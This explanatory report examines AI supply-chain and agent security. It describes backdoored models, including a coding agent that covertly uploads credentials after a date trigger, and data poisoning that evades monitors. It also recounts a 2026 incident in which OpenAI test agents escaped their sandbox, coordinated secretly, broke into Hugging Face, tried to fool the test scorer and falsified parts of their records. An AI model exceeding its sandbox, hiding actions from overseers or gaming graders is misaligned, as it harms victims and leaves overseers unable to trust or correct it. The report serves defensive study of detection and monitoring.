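HiddenLayer published the attacker's domains, so companies can search their old DNS logs for infected machines. The search may also find machines infected by six other fake models, which another account had uploaded on April 24 with almost the same script.

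Prompt inspection had no prompts to examine, because the theft did not require running a model. Ordinary code caused the harm, as with ShieldNet's malicious tools. If a coding agent had downloaded the files for the user, though, its tool-call log would have contained the command that started the script.

### How a backdoor in the weights works

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of poisoning. Researchers train a small model to name capital cities and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the answer to agree with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model normally answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question.

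The phrase is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. A working backdoor activates on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger. On other prompts, the model's accuracy does not change (it stays at about 88% in this example), so an ordinary test would not distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without access to the developer's computers, because developers train models on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text this requires. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Larger models generally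 received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word).

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They tested this by comparing the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

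Gibberish does little harm and users would soon notice it, but Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They also tested a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and one that made a finished chat model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

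The study did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study also did not try to make an agent take harmful actions. It shows that a very small amount of text can plant a hidden behaviour, but not that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal data.

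### Why screening the training data can fail

Developers can screen training data before using it, but some harmful data looks harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data can also pass a test of its effects and still create a backdoor later.

In one experiment, researchers told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

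Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model separate the effect of the name Michael from that of the number task, which it can't do if every training example includes both. Once it has seen the task without the name or any influence from German, it connects German with the name.

A similar experiment trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked for such behaviour. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions that came with the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate was 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate hardly changed.

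These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose, and unrelated clean data often had little or no effect. But the results suggest that a company that buys training data from several suppliers could train a test model on each dataset separately, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by combining them.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested screening more directly. At Anthropic, they asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, so passing the monitor does not prove that data is safe. A real attacker might not get to practise this way, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.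 Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.

Poisoning also works on data used to train agents to browse the web or use tools. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information over 80% of the time when the trigger was present. Four guardrail models and a defence that examines the weights all failed to detect or prevent the attack.

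### What a download and its checksum reveal

All this can happen before a customer's network is involved. When the customer downloads the finished model, a network monitor can record the site, the time and the amount of data. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is about 16 GB. Poisoning changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so the clean and poisoned versions look the same in the flow records.

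A proxy that decrypts the download can copy the whole file, but it has no known pattern to search for, and the weights don't store the trigger as readable text. When a customer uses a model through an API, they don't download it, so the proxy has no model file to inspect.

A matching checksum shows that nobody has changed the file since its release, not that the publisher's version is safe. Many people run compressed copies made by third parties. Compression changes the weights, so the copy's checksum can't match the original's, and whoever made the copy could have added a backdoor.

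Provenance records list a model's origins, such as its training data and the earlier model its developer started from. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that provenance records, checksums and digital signatures make a model's history more transparent but do not establish that the model behaves safely. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good records can still work out which of its models were trained on it.

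### Searching a model for its trigger

Anyone who has the weights can look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft found three signs of one:

- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and can repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too.

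Microsoft's scanner uses all three and works without information about what the backdoor does. It gives the model the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which makes the model output memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, tests how each one affects the model, and ranks them as possible triggers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models tested, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%, which matters to a site that wants to scan many thousands of models.

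Backdoors with varied outputs are harder to find. In tests on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all. A backdoor that adapted an agent's actions to each task could be of this kind. The scanner also can't examine closed models, and Microsoft recommends it only as part of a wider defence.

Some triggers are not fixed phrases. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that researchers have moved from odd words towards triggers that blend into normal sentences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 pieces of text from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. They tested only whether sampling exposes a model's poison, not Microsoft's whole scanner. But a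 scanner that ranks phrases can't find a trigger that is missing from the sampled text.

Defenders can also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features almost perfectly separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts, in models backdoored to switch from English to French or German. In both studies, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Such a monitor can raise an alarm only once the trigger appears, so it has to work quickly enough to stop the behavior that the trigger sets off.

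### An agent that uploads credentials when the year changes

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into two small open models that carry out programming tasks. The trigger is the date that the application gives the model. The agent behaves normally until that date reaches 2026, then adds a tool call that uploads the user's credentials to an outsider's cloud storage. The researchers used a storage address that did not exist.

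When the trigger was present, the agents attempted the upload on at least 99.6% of requests, usually alongside the tool call the user needed. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload. The models learned to leave it out from training data whose replies never mentioned it, although the researchers had not rewarded them for hiding it.

Suppose a company installed such an agent in 2025, and in January 2026 a developer asks it to fix a bug. The table shows what each source could record if the agent's upload succeeded.

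| Source | What it could record | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Network monitor without decryption | A small upload to a large cloud provider | What the agent sent, and whether anyone had asked for it |
| TLS inspection | The storage address and the credentials | Why the agent sent them |
| Host telemetry | The agent starting a command that connects to the cloud provider | Whether the developer had asked for an upload |
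| Prompt inspection | A normal request and the correct date | Any planted instruction, because there is none |
| Tool-call monitoring | The full upload command beside the legitimate one | What made the model issue it |
| The agent's reply | An account of the bug fix | The upload |

A domain allowlist would block the upload unless the company also uses that cloud provider. If it does, the company would need to check who owns the storage, as with Claude's Files API.

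An investigator who noticed the upload would probably suspect prompt injection and search everything the agent had read. A monitoring tool such as AgentSight could link the upload to one exchange with the model, but that exchange would contain no malicious text. The investigator would next suspect a malicious tool, but the cause is in the model's weights, and no record of the incident would show that.

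An investigator could test the model by replaying the task in an isolated environment and changing one detail at a time. Pallakonda and colleagues made a similar comparison, using the same requests with different years. The poisoned models attempted the upload on at most 0.6% of requests dated before 2026. But an investigator would first have to guess that the date mattered, and another backdoor could depend on a region, an account or a topic.

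### Finding the backdoor before or during the upload

The company would not have found the backdoor with ordinary tests. Pallakonda and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a clean one, trained the same way on the same conversations minus the poisoned half. Four standard tests of safety and truthfulness could not distinguish the two because none created the condition that triggers the backdoor.

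Making the models' outputs more random worked better. At the highest setting, the poisoned models attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests without the trigger. The clean twins never did in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which command to look for. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would need a classifier to recognise suspicious commands, and the study did not test the method with one.

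A site that hosts models could also measure how far training had moved a model's weights from the original model's. By one statistical measure, the poisoned models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as their clean twins. To make this comparison, the site would have to train a clean twin itself, using training details that a dishonest publisher could misstate.

The company running the agent could instead check every tool call before it runs. One research monitor does this in two stages. A small classifier first looks at the command alone, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If it rates the command critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified the command.

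| Monitor | Malicious uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms, but the smallest language model wrongly approved two uploads that the classifier had caught. With Qwen3.5-2B, a company whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day would still get about 173 false alarms daily. The reported rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious. Malicious calls would be rarer in normal use, so the classifier would pass about 16% of calls to the language model instead of 43%, reducing the average delay to about 200 milliseconds.

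The perfect detection rate applies to a single upload command, repeated in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but an obvious upload of credentials is easy to detect. Pallakonda and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Zhang and Pei in which a poisoned agent disguised its leak as a request to retrieve information. The guardrails that Zhang and Pei tested did not stop it. To catch such a leak, a monitor would have to detect that the request contained private details the task did not need.

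## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents: what each side's monitoring noticed

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face after escaping the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. No outsider had hijacked or poisoned the agents. Both companies later published accounts of what their monitoring had recorded, so readers can compare the victim's evidence with the developer's.

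### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent tries to exploit a known flaw in a program. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server.

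The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began to misuse the package server, first to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

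Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

### Who noticed what

The table lists the main signals in order. Most come from OpenAI's report. The entry for July 11 and 12 comes from SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor.

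| Date (2026) | Place | Type of data | Who noticed | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | OpenAI's research systems | Agent activity | An internal team | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | OpenAI's research systems | A port sweep (a search for open services on other machines) | A security tool, then on-call staff | ExploitGym agents were responsible, but the test could continue |
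| July 5 | OpenAI's package server | An outage, then the server's accounts and settings | A monitoring system, then responders | Someone had gained administrator control of the server |
| July 11–12 | Two public repositories on Hugging Face | Files and their upload history | An outside threat-intelligence service | It catalogued 544 items, which the vendor later analysed |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's production servers | Program behaviour and security logs | A language model, then the security team | An intrusion by an automated system of unknown origin |
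| July 19 | OpenAI's research systems | Unusual calls to an identity service | A security tool, then responders | Agents were misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | An outside storage account | Stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident |

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage the alerts from its security tools. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model separates real signals from daily noise, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) names two of the sources: runtime analysis, which examines what programs do on the servers, and the security logs in the company's SIEM.

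Correlating alerts can help reveal an intrusion when each alert could have an innocent explanation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program that processes datasets starts a command shell. An hour later, the same server's account requests a list of the company's other clusters (groups of linked servers), and that evening an unfamiliar machine joins the private network. Routine maintenance or a new laptop could explain any one of these alerts. A fixed rule could connect them only if an engineer had foreseen the combination. A language model can read alerts in different formats, identify those that involve the same server or account, and assess whether an intrusion explains them better than three unrelated events.

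The model reads ordinary server and network records and could detect a human intruder in the same way, so this monitoring is not AI-specific.

Hugging Face's system connected the signals but did not rate the result as critical, so it didn't page the on-call staff, and the team lost time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that correlation was missing, but Hugging Face's disclosure contradicts this. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* also attributes the delay to a failure to escalate.

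The delay mattered because the agents took under 13 hours, mostly during a weekend, to go from running code on one server to having administrator control in several clusters. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It gives no recall or false positive rate for the triage. A lower threshold for paging would have helped, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

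### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of how it worked out what the agents had done after it detected the intrusion. The agents had taken over a third party's code sandbox and used it as a base. Hugging Face recovered their logs from this sandbox, decoded the commands, and matched them to its own records from its API and the servers that process datasets. This gave it many of the agents' commands, but not their prompts or reasoning.

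Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. Many of the actions took place outside Hugging Face. About 4,900 date from July 9 and 10, before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production servers. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions. Hatagale counts 56 actions that sent data out, about 0.3% of the total, so an analyst reading the log in order would have to read through many failed or preparatory actions to find the thefts.

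Hugging Face used language models for this analysis too. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

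The agents had encoded much of the data they stole, so a plain text search found only about a quarter of the secrets that the team eventually recovered. The rest were also in the logs, but the team could read them only after GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs.

According to noze, the agents read an internal database, but the network flow logs showed no transfer large enough for them to have copied it in bulk.

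### Why the command traffic blended in

The agents controlled the servers they had broken into by passing commands and results through public websites rather than a server of their own. The websites included text-sharing sites, services that record web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face itself. These sites have so many legitimate users that their domain names do not raise suspicion, as was true of OpenAI's API in the SesameOp case.

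The agents installed one control program on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds, it fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. In a connection log, this would look like routine traffic between a Hugging Face server and Hugging Face, because those servers regularly handle datasets.

The regular timing was a better clue than the destination. A network monitor can detect, without decrypting the traffic, that a connection repeats every five seconds, although harmless programs also check for updates at fixed intervals. TLS inspection would reveal which dataset the program was using, but the encoding would still hide some of the content. Host telemetry could show that the program making the requests was not part of the normal dataset software.

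A company can also limit which sites each program may contact. A program that processes datasets has little reason to visit a text-sharing site, so such a limit could have blocked some of the command traffic or at least triggered an alert. The limit would have been less useful against the control program, because that program's dataset was on a site the servers needed for normal work.

Evidence that Hugging Face had not collected also remained on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside investigators searched a link-shortening service in September 2026. The agents had used the service to create almost a million links, and the investigators recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners and said the code duplicated material it already had. However,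 it did not know about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months.

### OpenAI's warnings before and after the breach

OpenAI had a clear warning two weeks before the break-in. On June 27, the security tool detected a port sweep. Like the website attacks in the ANT experiment, port sweeps can stand out on the network even when the traffic is encrypted. Responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were also using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless said there was no need to stop the test.

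Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package server, which stopped working. Responders then found an unauthorised account, along with added software that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again and found a new way to leave messages.

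OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, at the time of the outage. But the responders on June 27 had already identified it, so better detection alone might not have changed the decision to restart the tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual calls to an identity service led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. The calls were part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

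About five and a half hours passed between that alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials. Some were credentials for the security tool's sensors, so an intruder might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after finding that an attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

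This was nine days after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face and four days after the public disclosure. The automatic alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from conventional security or infrastructure monitoring, not from a monitor reading the agents' prompts or reasoning.

### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. It had not applied them to this test, so it bases this claim on experiments it ran afterwards.

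One guardrail is a set of classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking tasks. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' high-risk outputs in ExploitGym. This is weak evidence that they could detect the intrusion, because ExploitGym tasks require working attacks. The classifiers would also flag an agent doing what the researchers wanted, so an alert would not show that an agent had begun attacking a real company.

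The other is auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. This is better evidence, since the reviewer judges specific actions. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged, and it chose runs it already knew were part of the incident. Recorded runs also can't show what a persistent agent would have tried after being blocked.

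OpenAI also found that its coding product's standard instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. That result concerns prevention and is little evidence of how well a monitor would detect the remaining attempts.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the setup that failed. Its results make it plausible that auto-review would have raised an alarm, but they don't show how reliably it would have done so or whether staff would have stopped the test.

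### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they choose an action. A reasoning monitor gives this text and the agent's tool calls to another model, which checks them for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security controls. If that model finds any, the monitor alerts a person or pauses the agent.

On the network, an agent that visited the message board was contacting the package server, as all the agents did to install software. The agents' reasoning revealed much more. One agent wrote, "We've found other agents!" From reasoning like this, a monitor could learn that agents meant to work alone had started to cooperate, without having to guess it from the traffic.

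Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, not in research tests such as ExploitGym. It says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A monitor would probably have raised some alarm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, and OpenAI found that they were very explicit about trying to deceive the automated scorer. Even a monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 1,200 agents on the board would flag about 12 on average. However, the agents behaved in similar ways, so a monitor that missed one might miss many others for the same reason.

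But OpenAI's claim is about a monitor it didn't have in July. It expanded its monitoring after the incident and says that hindsight helped it improve its recall of this kind of behaviour. Testing a monitor on the incident that shaped it is like testing a classifier on its training examples. OpenAI reports no test on a different incident and no false positive rate. Even if the monitor had correctly paged staff, they might not have stopped the agents, since they had let the test continue after the alert on June 27.

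### What the victim and the developer could each learn

The two companies' records answer different questions.

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems did the agents reach? | Server, API and network logs | Tool calls and their results |
| What commands did they run? | Logs recovered from the third-party sandbox | Tool calls in the agents' transcripts |
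| Which model was responsible? | Unknown at the time of the disclosure | The record of each test run |
| How did the agents cooperate? | Parts of the command traffic | Messages on the package server |
| Why did they attack? | Inference from what they searched for and took | Their written reasoning |

Reading agents' reasoning can change the conclusion about their motive. The agents obtained datasets with solutions to the test, so to Hugging Face this looked like a theft of answers. OpenAI also describes it as an attempt to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

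Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way, and wanted to find out how to fool it. An investigator with only the list of stolen files could not have discovered this.

The developer's records have their own weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received.

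Investigators can use Hugging Face's logs as an independent check on the agents' transcripts. If a transcript contains a harmless command but a server recorded a different one at that moment, they have a reason to distrust the transcript. This comparison requires the two companies to share records, which they began to do only on July 20.

### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI is changing its network controls because blocking direct internet access was not enough. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet through another service, such as a package server. Separate firewalls will enforce the limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop an agent that takes over a server from changing them. OpenAI plans to monitor the remaining connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. It is also adding sensors on the machines and decoys that raise an alarm if an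 agent touches them.

OpenAI is extending reasoning monitoring to training runs and tests of its most advanced models, and aims eventually to cover every task in which a model can use tools. METR estimated in October 2026 that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

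OpenAI has also changed its procedures for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the staff who received the June 27 alert would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.
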